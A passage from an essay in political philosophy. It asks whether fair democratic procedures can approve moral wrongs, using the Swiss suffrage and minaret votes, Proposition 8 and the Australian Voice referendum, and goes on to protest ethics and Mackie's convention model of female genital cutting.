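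The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a similar worry when the House of Commons voted on assisted dying in September 2026. He abstained because he did not want to "unduly influence the debate" (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270, although they had passed an almost identical one by 23 votes the year before. Unless something important had changed in between, at least one of those majorities was wrong. The losers of such a close vote have little reason to conclude that they were mistaken.

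Keeping voters apart to make them independent would be a bad idea. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that independence and competence are in tension. People often become better informed by learning from the same sources, which also makes their errors more alike. Members of a jury all hear the same witnesses, for example, so if the evidence is misleading, a bigger jury will be misled too. In an earlier paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. This theorem also gives education and discussion an importance they lack in Condorcet's version.

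### Why Estlund does not rely on the theorem

Estlund has several reasons for not resting his view on Condorcet's theorem. Political choices often involve more than two options, and even if voters choose the better of the final two, a better one may have dropped out earlier. Slovenians could vote for or against one law, but not for a version with stricter safeguards. The theorem also implies high accuracy only if voters are clearly better than chance. Estlund doubts that we can assume they are better than chance, because he thinks people can easily be worse. In a sexist society, most voters may be wrong about women's rights nearly every time, and adding more such voters makes a wrong decision more likely. Moral change often starts when a minority is right and the majority shares a prejudice.

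According to Peter, Estlund also objects that arguments from the theorem demand too much deference. If Ana believed the majority was 97.7% likely to be right, she would have a strong reason to give up her opinion. Estlund wants to explain why she should withhold the drug even if she has good reason to think the voters were wrong.

He therefore needs the procedure to be right only somewhat more often than chance, but it is not clear how much more. A procedure that is right 58% of the time beats a coin toss, yet hardly anyone would expect a jailer to keep a man in prison if juries were right only that often. Juries have authority because we think they do much better. If democracies do only slightly better than chance on contested moral questions, the comparison with juries gives Ana a rather weak reason to comply. A stronger reason would be that the country needs a common rule and she had a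 fair say in making it.

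## When a fair vote approves a moral wrong

Unlike Ana, who could vote in the referendum she lost, Swiss women had no vote on 1 February 1959, when the country's men decided whether women should vote in federal elections. The men rejected women's suffrage by 654,939 votes to 323,727, according to the Swiss Parliament's history of the campaign.

Hardly anyone now defends that result, and many people think majorities have made similar mistakes much more recently. Someone who judges decisions by their process can look for a fault in the procedure, such as excluded voters, false information or intimidation. If there is none, they must either accept the result or appeal to a limit on acceptable outcomes, as Estlund does when he argues that democratic authority does not extend to the worst laws.

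### Votes for women in Switzerland

The 1959 referendum grew out of a dispute about civil defence. The government wanted to require women to serve, and women's associations replied that it couldn't impose new duties on people who had no vote. According to EBSCO's *Swiss Women Gain the Right to Vote*, the resistance to suffrage came from traditional ideas about gender and from a military culture in which only men were citizen-soldiers. Tying the vote to military service is at least an argument, but it was hard to reconcile with a plan to make women serve too.

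After protests by women's associations, the government held another referendum on 7 February 1971, and this time 66% of the men voted yes. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still barred women from cantonal votes until the Federal Supreme Court ordered it to admit them in 1990 (nadja.co, *On this day in 1971*, 2024).

The 1959 procedure was obviously flawed because it excluded the people whose rights were at stake. But only men voted in 1971 as well, so if excluding women made the first result illegitimate, it seems to make the second illegitimate too. One could answer that the men had no authority to keep women out and needed none to stop doing so, just as someone who has wrongly locked a door needs no permission to unlock it. That seems right, but it assumes that women had a claim to vote before any procedure gave them one, and the men could not have settled by voting whether women had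 that claim.

### Same-sex marriage in California

In May 2008, California's Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. On 4 November, voters overrode it by passing Proposition 8, which added a ban to the state constitution. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 8, Same-Sex Marriage Ban Initiative (2008)* gives the certified result as 7,001,084 to 6,401,482, or 52.24% in favour.

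The measure's sponsors later argued in court that marriage between men and women encourages people to have and raise children responsibly, and that the state was entitled to be cautious about redefining it. They denied wanting to dishonour gay people. During the campaign, they had warned that schools would have to teach that gay marriage was the same as traditional marriage. The pollster David Fleischer found that among undecided voters, parents with children at home moved most towards the ban.

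Gay Californians could vote and campaign, so the best complaint about the process is about the warning about schools. If that warning was false and changed about 300,000 votes, just over 2% of the total, it decided the result. But it was partly a prediction, and it also appealed to many parents' sincere belief that the two kinds of marriage were not equal. Correcting the facts would not have changed that belief. The sponsors had a complaint too, because some of their donors said opponents had harassed them, but a secret ballot protects voters from most such pressure.

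A federal judge ruled in 2010 that California's ban on same-sex marriage violated the US Constitution, and same-sex weddings resumed in June 2013. The US Supreme Court never decided whether the judge was right, because state officials had refused to defend the ban and the court held that the ban's sponsors had no standing to defend it themselves. In November 2024, Californians voted by about 63% to 37% to remove the ban from their constitution.

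### Minarets in Switzerland

On 29 November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters and a majority of the cantons approved a ban on new minarets. According to Swissinfo, polls had predicted that 53% would reject it, and the government, most parties, the churches and business leaders opposed it.

That day the justice minister, Widmer-Schlumpf (2009), said in *Federal Council press conference on the popular vote of 29 November 2009* that Switzerland's four existing minarets could stay and that Muslims could still build mosques and worship in them. She said the result reflected a fear that fundamentalists would create parallel societies that ignored Swiss law. The government took this fear seriously but didn't think banning minarets would counter extremism. It had also concluded that the ban conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights.

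Voters probably knew what they were doing. Ruffieux (2009) pointed out in *The Trap of Laissez-Faire*, an editorial in the newspaper *Le Temps*, that they had been told in the official brochure that the ban would be "a sign of rejection for the Muslims who live in our country".

A better complaint is that the vote excluded many of the people it affected, which matters to anyone who thinks people should have a say in such decisions. Most Muslims in Switzerland were immigrants, according to The Aquila Report's *Switzerland votes to ban new minarets*, and residents without Swiss citizenship could not vote. But the ban won by about 400,000 votes, roughly the number of Muslims in the country including children, so their votes would almost certainly not have defeated it. The ban remains in the constitution, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declared two complaints inadmissible because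 the applicants were not planning to build a minaret.

### The Indigenous Voice in Australia

On 14 October 2023, Australians rejected a constitutional amendment by about 60% to 40%. It would have created an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, a permanent body to advise parliament and the government on matters affecting Indigenous people. The Voice could not have blocked any law.

Opponents said the constitution should not give some citizens a body of their own because of their ancestry, and that the proposal left too many details for parliament to decide. Some Indigenous opponents wanted a treaty first. Many supporters saw the result as a refusal to listen to people the country had dispossessed, and blamed it on false claims, such as that the Voice would threaten private land.

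Indigenous Australians could vote, and voting is compulsory. False claims would have had to mislead one voter in ten to change the result, which is possible but hard to show. The vote also took away no existing right. Like the Swiss vote of 1959, it left things as they were, so even its critics should call it a failure to make progress rather than moral regress. They may still be troubled that Indigenous people, who are only about 4% of the population, can win a national vote only if a great many others agree with them.

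### Ely and the duty to explain

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, wanted judges to be able to overturn some democratic decisions without imposing their own values. *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978) builds on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case. The footnote suggested that courts should look harder at laws that block the usual ways of getting bad laws repealed, and at laws directed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom prejudice may prevent from protecting themselves through politics.

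Ely thinks the Supreme Court under Earl Warren, in the 1950s and 1960s, followed both suggestions. As he reads its decisions, the court told officials that if they gave something to people like themselves, they had to give it to everybody or have a convincing reason not to. In his view, the court did not pick out certain goods as so important that everyone must have them.

The exclusion of Swiss women is an easy case for Ely, because the people with power were keeping others out. The duty to explain extends his theory to the other bans. Switzerland could have forbidden all religious towers, but it let churches keep building steeples. California didn't have to offer marriage to anyone, but once it offered it to straight couples, it owed gay couples an explanation for excluding them.

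It is doubtful that this duty is still procedural. Ely himself says that an equal part in making laws is not self-evidently linked to an equal share of their benefits, since a majority can outvote a minority. He connects the two through the American idea of representation, which holds that the majority should govern in the interest of the whole people. That requirement concerns what laws do to people as well as how legislators make them. Judges also have to decide which explanations are convincing. A law against burglary treats burglars worse than other people, and examining how officials counted the votes can't show whether gay couples have a better complaint than burglars.

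### Christiano and Brettschneider on the values behind voting

Thomas Christiano argues for limits on what majorities may decide, and he derives them from the same principle that makes voting fair. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he calls this principle public equality. It requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see. Because people disagree about justice, a society can do this by giving everyone an equal say in common decisions and leaving people free to run their own lives. It must therefore protect freedom of conscience, association and expression, as well as privacy and an economic minimum.

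Christiano thinks a majority's decision has no authority if it clearly violates the core of these rights. He compares this to promising. Keeping a promise may normally be valuable in itself, but not if the promise was to do something seriously immoral.

Corey Brettschneider agrees that voting and rights rest on the same values of equality, autonomy and reciprocity, but he thinks a fair vote always has some value. In *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*, he imagines a judge called Margaret who must decide whether to strike down the result of a referendum. One of her colleagues would always let it stand, and another would always strike it down if it conflicted with democratic values. Margaret weighs the harm the result does against the harm of overruling the voters. A limit on the brightness of holiday lights may restrict people's freedom a little, but not enough to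 justify overruling the voters. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1967, did far more harm than overruling the majority would. Brettschneider says democracy lost something even in that case, because it would have been better if the majority had got it right.

Christiano answers by imagining a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision has some weight, it is hard to see how one person's missing vote could outweigh a whole legislature's decision, yet a court should clearly overturn that decision. Brettschneider could reply that the harm is in singling out a citizen as inferior, which is serious even if it affects no election. If so, they will often agree about what a court should do.

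The minaret ban is a harder case for Christiano than for Brettschneider. Christiano thinks even major injustices can have democratic authority, as long as they don't publicly deny anyone's equality. But the Swiss disagreed about whether this ban did. The government had called it a sign of rejection in its brochure, and on the day of the result Widmer-Schlumpf said that it was not a rejection of the Muslim community. Christiano has to settle that dispute before he can say whether the ban has democratic authority. Brettschneider can say that the ban leaves Muslims free to worship but singles out their religion for worse treatment, and weigh that against the vote. This seems a better description of the case, although it gives Margaret no way to decide how much weight each side deserves.

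Christiano also has a complaint about process. He calls a group a persistent minority if it never or almost never gets its way in votes. Its members take part on equal terms each time but have no real influence, so he thinks the majority's authority over them is defective. He suggests giving such groups some self-government or strong rights to be consulted, and applies this to indigenous peoples. The Voice would have been a mild form of consultation. If Indigenous Australians are a persistent minority, the majority voted down a partial remedy for a flaw in its own authority. Whether they are one is open to argument, since in 1967 more than 90% of Australian voters approved removing two constitutional provisions that discriminated against them. One would have to look at decades of decisions to find out.

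### Dworkin and Waldron

Ronald Dworkin thinks overturning a majority's decision may not harm democracy. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he calls the charge that judicial review is undemocratic "the snake in the garden". Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down laws, usually for violating a constitution. Dworkin holds that people owe a majority obedience only if it treats them with equal concern and respect. If terrorists decide your fate by majority vote, the result does not bind you, even if they let you vote too.

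In 1989 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas ban on burning the flag. Dworkin thought nobody lost any share in self-government as a result, because everyone gained a freedom that self-government requires. This is true only if the court was right about free speech, and he accepted that a court damages democracy if it gets such a question wrong, just as a legislature does. Dworkin called his limit on majority rule a condition of democracy, but applying it requires a judgement about which rights people have, so it is an outcome standard.

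Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about which outcomes are morally wrong. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) describes a society in which most people take rights seriously but still disagree, in good faith, about issues such as abortion and affirmative action. They need a way to decide, and Waldron argues that giving the decision to judges only changes who votes, since the US Supreme Court often decides cases five to four. A citizen who loses in the legislature can be told that she had an equal say in electing it. Waldron finds no comparable answer for a citizen who loses in court, because judges don't represent anyone.

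Waldron therefore considers two readings of Dworkin's condition for legitimate democracy. If it requires people to hold the correct view of one another's rights, no political system has ever been legitimate. If it only requires them to take one another's rights seriously and try to work out what they are, many democracies meet it. Waldron adds that someone who loses a vote about rights is a victim of tyranny only if the majority is wrong and has denied that person's own rights. The danger is greatest when the people whose rights are denied are also the ones who keep losing the votes.

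This is a strong reply to Dworkin, but it applies to fewer of the disputed votes than it seems to. Waldron assumes universal suffrage, so he has no reason to defend the Swiss men of 1959. He says women could object on grounds of equality if they were shut out of a procedure for deciding who may take part. He also defends legislatures, with their committees, hearings and repeated debates, but the Swiss parliament opposed the minaret ban, and voters put Proposition 8 into California's constitution without the legislature. Someone could accept Waldron's whole argument and still think a yes-or-no referendum is a poor way to decide what a minority may do.

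Waldron concedes in a footnote, persuaded by Dworkin, that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. The minaret ban has the form of a general rule, but everyone knew it was about Islam.

Waldron never claims that majorities are always right. A Swiss voter can agree with him about who should decide, obey the minaret ban and still call it moral regress. People can use an outcome constraint to judge a vote without anyone having the power to cancel it. Whether anyone should have that power depends on how well they would use it.

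### Courts, supermajorities and repeat votes

Christiano would let courts strike down laws only if they reliably strike down those that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He isn't sure American courts do. Waldron cites a count of 170 American labour laws that judges struck down between 1880 and 1935. He also notes that in the 1960s, Britain's Parliament legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults without a court forcing it to. Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, challenge Ely's assumption that judges protect minorities better than legislators do.

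Waldron allows that judges may help when a prejudiced public faces a more sympathetic elite, because judges have less to fear from angry voters. Switzerland in 2009 looks rather like this, though Swiss courts cannot strike down a constitutional amendment that voters have approved. Parliament can also apply a very narrow outcome constraint by keeping a proposed amendment off the ballot if it violates the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture.

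Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that courts don't have to be better than legislatures at identifying rights. If failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, it makes sense to let either body block a law that may violate one. Criminal courts similarly risk acquitting the guilty to avoid convicting the innocent. Fallon's argument suits the Swiss minaret ban, since a court that wrongly blocked it would only have allowed a few unwanted minarets. It is less helpful for abortion, where each side thinks the other's law would violate someone's rights. Rosalind Dixon defends a weaker kind of review, in which courts can object to a law but the legislature has the last word.

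Requiring a supermajority protects whatever is already law, including injustices, so it is a less neutral alternative to relying on judges than it looks. A 60% threshold would have blocked both Proposition 8 and the minaret ban, but a two-thirds threshold would have denied Swiss women the vote in 1971, when just under two thirds of voters (66%) approved it. Switzerland already requires a majority of cantons as well as of voters, as Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) explains, and this did not stop the minaret ban. A larger majority could be required only for taking rights away, but someone would have to decide which proposals do that. Opponents of Proposition 8 thought it removed a right, while many of its supporters thought the court had invented that right six months earlier.

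Repeat votes let majorities correct their mistakes without anyone overruling them. Swiss men changed their decision after 12 years and Californians after 16. But a woman who was 75 in 1959 probably never voted in a federal election, and while women waited, they could only persuade men or protest. Repeat votes would be fairer if the people who want a restriction had to win them. The minaret ban, for example, could have been written to expire after ten years, so that its supporters would have had to win another vote in 2019 to keep it.

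## Protest and disruption where deliberation is unequal

In 1959, Swiss women who wanted the vote could argue or protest, but they couldn't outvote the men. People who judge moral change by its process usually prefer argument to protest. But if only men sit in parliament and vote in referendums, they can end the argument whenever they like, so telling women to stick to argument helps the men.

### Young's activist and deliberative democrat

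In 2001 the political philosopher Iris Marion Young published a dialogue about this problem between two invented characters, a deliberative democrat and an activist. It later appeared in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young, 2014). The deliberative democrat thinks that people who disagree should exchange reasons until they reach an agreement everyone can accept. The activist prefers pickets, boycotts and occupations, though he rejects deliberate violence against people. He doesn't despise reasons, but he uses slogans and mockery because he thinks arguments alone rarely get the public's attention. He makes four charges against deliberation, and the deliberative democrat finds the later ones harder to answer.

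The activist first complains that powerful people deliberate behind closed doors. In 1999, for example, ministers met in Seattle to negotiate World Trade Organization rules that would affect the world's poorest people, and the committees worked in private. The deliberative democrat readily agrees that a closed meeting is undemocratic however well its members reason, and she would probably join the protest outside.

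The activist then says that opening hearings to the public isn't enough, because to speak at one, people have to find out about it, get time off work, arrange childcare and understand the procedure. In 1990 Oregon held 46 community meetings on what its health plan for the poor should cover. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, reports that 70% of the 1,003 participants worked in health care and only 9.4% had no medical insurance. The deliberative democrat accepts that this is unfair, but thinks the activist should take part and persuade the organisers to recruit the people who are missing.

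His third charge is that existing institutions have already fixed the agenda. Young describes a county that invites welfare recipients and their advocates onto a board to oversee a harsh new welfare law. The board may decide where to put welfare offices and how to run childcare assistance, but not how many offices to open or who qualifies for the assistance. The advocates refuse to join and plan sit-ins at the state's social services department instead. The deliberative democrat calls this unhelpful, since the board could at least make a bad law work less badly. Young thinks the deliberative democrat has no adequate answer unless she also supports forums, mostly outside official policymaking, where people can question the basic arrangements.

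The activist distrusts even those forums, because people at every level of an unequal society may share assumptions that hide the injustice. Young writes that Americans argue fiercely about poverty, but nearly all assume that the solution is to make poor people fitter for the job market. They could reach an agreement that seems free and still be wrong in a way that suits the powerful. Pottle similarly argues in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* that the mass media supply concepts that favour advantaged groups, even when a debate has fair rules.

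Young thinks democracy needs both the deliberative democrat and the activist, although people usually can't serve on a board and picket it at the same time.

### Replies to the activist

Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, doubts that citizens have to choose between protest and deliberation. The US senator Carol Moseley Braun persuaded a committee to reject the renewal of a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. When two colleagues revived the renewal as an amendment, she gave a furious speech, threatened to hold up the Senate's business, and won. The literary scholar Stanley Fish thinks she changed no minds and simply made it too embarrassing to vote against the Senate's only Black member. Perhaps nobody can know whether he is right. But Robertson points out that Moseley Braun combined pressure with a moral argument, and that she could do neither in the Senate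 if people like her refused to enter it.

Robertson also finds the fourth charge puzzling. The people most likely to attend a forum for questioning basic arrangements are those who suffer under them and their allies. They may share some of the prevailing assumptions, but if the activist won't talk even to them, he will be changing society for them without asking what they want.

*Deliberativist responses to activist challenges* (Talisse, 2005) defends deliberation against Young's charges and raises challenges to activism in return. Talisse's later books describe a danger that seems relevant here. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *There’s Nothing Inevitable or Permanent About Democracy*, he thinks that people who talk mainly to those who share their views tend to adopt more radical versions of them. An activist who avoids his opponents therefore loses a check on his own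 mistakes, even if he is right that the county's board is a trap. The same could happen to officials in a closed committee.

Marey (2012), in *Breves reflexiones sobre el desafío del activista a la política deliberativa*, argues that Young conflates the claim that free and equal deliberation is the standard for judging political decisions with the claim that deliberating is always the best way to act. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and needs the first to explain what is wrong with the Oregon meetings. So a person who judges moral change by its process doesn't have to condemn every sit-in, but does need to say when one is justified.

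### Fung's four principles

Archon Fung, a political scientist, proposes an ethics for people who believe in deliberation but live in an unequal society. He thinks it would be foolish for them to rely only on persuasion when their opponents won't listen. But if they behaved like everyone else in politics, their belief would make no difference to what they do. He models his answer on civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it openly to correct a serious injustice.

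Fidelity means loyalty both to deliberation as a way of making decisions and to the liberal society in which the activist lives. The activist accepts some bad decisions because the method is generally good, and wants to improve institutions rather than overthrow them. Charity means treating opponents as willing to reason in good faith until they prove otherwise. Exhaustion means making reasonable efforts to persuade them and to set up a fair discussion before using pressure. Proportionality limits the pressure to what the opponents' conduct warrants. The more they reject the rules of deliberation and the values behind it, the more forceful the pressure may be, but its purpose should still be to get them to reason.

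Fung describes four situations, in which the permitted pressure increases.

| Situation | Example | What the activist may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal, willing to reason** | Parents and teachers run a school together in a wealthy neighbourhood. | Persuade, and put up with some mistakes. |
| **Unequal, willing to reason** | Oregon's health meetings | Ask the organisers to offset the inequality, for example by choosing participants at random. |
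| **Unequal and unwilling, but open to pressure** | Harvard's dispute over wages | Use publicity, demonstrations and legal pressure, then civil disobedience if those fail. |
| **So hostile or unequal that fair discussion is out of reach** | World trade negotiations | Use any tactic that ordinary political ethics allows. |

In the last situation, the activist no longer has any special duties as a believer in deliberation. This gives people a motive to decide early that their opponents are hopeless. David Estlund's view, as Marey describes it, is a little stricter. He thinks duties of civility apply only while others generally keep them. When others stop, he thinks new duties replace the old ones, and these allow disruption but still limit what people may do.

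### Two sit-ins

In 2001 students and workers occupied Harvard's administrative offices for 21 days to demand a minimum wage of $10.25 an hour for everyone who worked at the university. Harvard's president, Neil Rudenstine, objected that coercion had no place in a community governed by discussion. A committee had already studied the question and found in 2000 that the university paid fairly. But as Fung recounts, Rudenstine had chosen its members, three administrators and five professors, and it heard testimony from students and workers but included none of them. The protesters reported dozens of meetings with administrators who wouldn't consider a living wage, and Harvard's governing body refused to see them.

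Fung concludes that the students had exhausted persuasion and that their disruption was proportionate. After the sit-in, Harvard appointed a new committee of ten professors, four students, three union members and two administrators. The committee found that Harvard's pay and contracting practices for its lower-paid workers fell short of those of a good employer.

An administrator could reply that the first committee had listened and disagreed, and that people who lose an argument often feel that nobody heard them. This objection is a problem for the principle of exhaustion. The first committee's membership is better evidence for Fung, because an outsider can check it without knowing what a fair wage is. The second committee's different answer suggests that membership mattered, although its members also knew that repeating the first answer might bring the students back.

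The sit-ins at lunch counters in the American South in 1960 are a more important case. In Nashville, shops sold goods to Black customers but wouldn't serve them lunch. Late in 1959, local ministers asked store owners to change this. Students also tested two department stores, where they sat down, asked why they couldn't eat there, and left when the managers refused to serve them. The sit-ins began in February 1960. The students followed written rules to be polite and not to hit back. White men attacked them later that month, and the police arrested about eighty students.

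When the mayor appointed a committee, the students showed charity by suspending the sit-ins to give it a chance. The committee included two Black college presidents but no students, and it proposed that each store keep one section for whites and integrate another. The students rejected this and resumed the protest, while Black families stopped shopping downtown. In April, after someone bombed the home of the students' lawyer, thousands marched to city hall. Diane Nash, one of the students, asked the mayor whether he thought it was wrong to discriminate by race, and he admitted that it was. Six stores began serving Black customers in May.

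Nashville fits Fung's principles well, except that he says pressure should always aim at deliberation. The students wanted to be served at lunch counters, much as the Harvard protesters wanted higher wages. Fung admits that the Harvard campaign wasn't mainly about deliberation but counts it as an example anyway, because of how it justified itself, how it acted and what it won. That seems sensible, since few people will risk jail just to improve deliberation. But the Nashville merchants had also lost a great deal of trade before Easter, so their change of policy doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

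### What the powerful could learn from a revolt

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks pressure can change people's moral beliefs as well as get them to deliberate. In a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, she argues that power biases moral thinking. People who can make others obey them can easily come to believe they are entitled to obedience, and they rarely hear from anyone who would tell them otherwise. Good arguments against slavery had existed for a long time, but slaveholders always found replies. On Anderson's account, changing people's minds took contention, her term for making claims on others in ways they can't easily ignore, from petitions and boycotts to strikes and revolts.

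At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work. Their strike for wages became a revolt, and the authorities killed several hundred of them. Parliament had banned British slave trading in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Slavery's defenders had said that the slaves were content and unfit for freedom. The strike and the planning behind it were evidence against both claims.

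One can object that Parliament learned only that slavery had become expensive and dangerous. It paid the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing, which doesn't look like moral insight. Some slaveholders also concluded from revolts that slaves were savages who needed firmer control. Anderson can answer that people seldom examine a belief that causes them no trouble, so the trouble may come first and the insight later. But then a revolt doesn't produce the insight by itself. Someone still has to explain what it shows, and others have to be willing to listen.

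Fung's principles also don't apply to the revolt. The principle of fidelity requires loyalty to a liberal society that is flawed but can improve, and people whom the law treated as property owed Jamaica no such loyalty.

### Whether protest changes minds

The best evidence on the 1960s concerns public attention and votes. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, 48% did, though the share soon fell. In August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder, which Wasow groups as "social control".

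Wasow compared counties with themselves over time and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, because rain keeps people off the streets but should have little other effect on how they vote months later. If places that happened to stay dry had more violence and then voted differently, the violence is the likely reason. He estimates that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, a wide range that leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and that it probably decided the election for Richard Nixon.

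Nonviolent protest had the most influence when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters. Organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because television stations were nearby. As with the photograph of Alan Kurdi, choosing what people see isn't necessarily manipulation. The beatings that viewers saw were real, and they were part of how Alabama normally kept Black people from voting.

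But voting for a party or naming a problem in a poll isn't the same as holding a moral view. In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) used surveys of more than 150,000 people to look for lasting changes in attitudes. He found that whites in counties that had civil rights protests in the early 1960s were more likely, decades later, to support affirmative action and less likely to resent Black people.

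Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites’ racial attitudes?*, reanalysed Mazumder's data. Mazumder had left out college education, and places with many students and graduates had more protests and also have more liberal whites. In his original analysis, a protest raised white support for affirmative action by two percentage points. When Biggs and colleagues included education and some other county characteristics, the figure fell to about one point, which could easily be chance. They tried three measures of protest and three attitudes, and only one of the nine combinations still showed a clear effect.

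Their result doesn't prove that protest had no lasting effect. Mazumder took his list of protests from the *New York Times*, which missed every protest in 20 of the 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960. Errors like these can hide a real effect. Comparing counties also can't detect a change that reached the whole country through television. But the reanalysis does show that liberal attitudes near old protest sites are not proof that protest persuades.

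Experiments can separate the effects of a protest from those of the place where it happens. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported that people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, supported the movement less. But in 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that such tactics can help a movement's moderates. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more if the other group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands didn't have this effect. These studies measured opinions minutes after people read a description. Also, approving of a moderate climate group needn't involve any new belief about what people owe to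 future generations.

Whether a protest succeeds may depend as much on who protests as on how they do it. Wasow cites a worldwide comparison in which 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, while 26% of violent ones did. But Borbáth and Dollbaum describe a study by Manekin and Mitts in which nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often if the protesters came from an excluded ethnic group. The people with the best case for protesting may therefore gain the least from protesting peacefully.

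### The same permission for the other side

Fung lists the prohibition of abortion among the causes that have inspired civil disobedience. In the late 1980s, members of the American group Operation Rescue sat in front of abortion clinics and let the police carry them away. They compared themselves to the civil rights movement. Someone who thinks they were wrong about abortion and the Nashville students were right about lunch counters can ask whether Fung's principles distinguish the two campaigns on grounds that don't depend on those opinions.

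Exhaustion doesn't clearly do so. The Supreme Court had taken most of the question away from legislatures in 1973, so opponents of abortion could say, like the Harvard students, that officials had closed the discussion. They could still campaign for new judges, but it took 49 years before a differently composed court overturned the decision in 2022. Fung asks for reasonable efforts but doesn't say how many years of failure are enough.

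Proportionality works better because it requires considering whom the disruption burdens. In Nashville, it mostly burdened stores that refused to serve the protesters. The clinic blockades mostly burdened patients, who had not shut anybody out of a debate. The blockades were also meant to prevent abortions that day, whether or not they persuaded anyone. These objections are to the tactics, so they would apply equally to people who blocked the entrance to a pregnancy centre run by opponents of abortion. If Operation Rescue had instead occupied the office of a politician who refused to meet its members, it would have had a much stronger claim under Fung's principles.

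The principles also exclude some movements outright, such as the white Citizens' Councils in the 1950s South, which got Black people fired for registering to vote or signing petitions for integrated schools. Their members already controlled the local institutions and used pressure to keep others out of the discussion. Someone applying the principles has to consider the councils' aims to see this, since one aim was to silence people, but doesn't have to decide whether segregation is wrong. Fung also allows more pressure against opponents who reject the values behind deliberation, such as political equality. His test is therefore neutral between many moral views, but it favors political equality.

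This still leaves the question of who counts as excluded. Opponents of abortion say that the unborn have the most at stake in the debate but can't speak in it, and animal rights activists say the same about animals. If they are right, the inequality is as great as any Fung describes, and Fung's principles would allow both groups a good deal of pressure. If fetuses and animals have no claim to representation, both groups are ordinary citizens who keep losing an argument. Without settling this, the judge can criticise how either group protests but can't decide how much pressure its cause would justify.

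## Campaigns by outsiders to change a community's norms

The students who sat in at Nashville's lunch counters lived in the city they were trying to change. Other campaigns are run by people far away who will never have to live under the new norm.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a recent proposal for a "civilizade", a crusade for civilisation, against the Mormons in Utah, who practised polygamy. Mill agreed that polygamy was a step backwards, but he denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised. He accepted that outsiders could send missionaries to preach against polygamy.

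Mill opposed using force to end Mormon polygamy, provided that the Mormons left other nations alone and let anyone who was dissatisfied move away, and that the people who suffered under the custom had not asked outsiders for help. These conditions suit adults better than children. A six-year-old whose parents are about to have her genitals cut can't move away or appeal to a foreign government. Mill's contrast between preaching and force also leaves out most of what campaigners do now, such as paying for classes and films or threatening to withdraw aid.

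### Why families might only be able to stop together

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Most parents who arrange it love their daughters, and in many places women defend it more actively than men.

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie compares female genital cutting with footbinding in China and argues that both are conventions of the marriage market. If men will marry only women who have been cut, a family that stops on its own ruins its daughter's chances of marriage, even if every other family would also like to stop. Mackie compares this to a theatre where everyone stands. Everyone would be more comfortable sitting, but a person who sits down alone can't see the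 stage.

Imperial edicts against footbinding failed in 1665 and 1847. In 1874, foreign missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the members' children could marry one another. Reformers later spread the idea nationally, and Chinese women took over leadership of the largest foreign-led society in 1908. In one rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919. But Mackie reports that when the anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed women about footbinding, almost none of them remembered hearing the campaign's message. The pledges may therefore deserve less credit than Mackie gives them.

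Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, put Mackie's idea into a simple model before testing it. A marriage brings a family a benefit b, and cutting a daughter costs it c, which is less than b. Families meet at random, and their children can marry only if both families cut or neither does. If a share p of families cut, the average payoffs are:

cutting: pb − c

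not cutting: (1 − p)b

These are equal when p = (b + c)/(2b). If b is 10 and c is 2, the tipping point is 60%. As long as more than 60% of families cut, each family does better by cutting, even though all would be better off if nobody did. If slightly more than 40% stop at the same time, cutting becomes the worse choice and the others should soon stop too.

If Mackie is right, a mother who would gladly give up cutting if her neighbours did can't act on her own opinion, and outsiders who help families stop together give them a choice they lacked. If families instead value cutting for its own sake, a campaign has to change what they value, which needs more justification.

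### The declarations in Senegal

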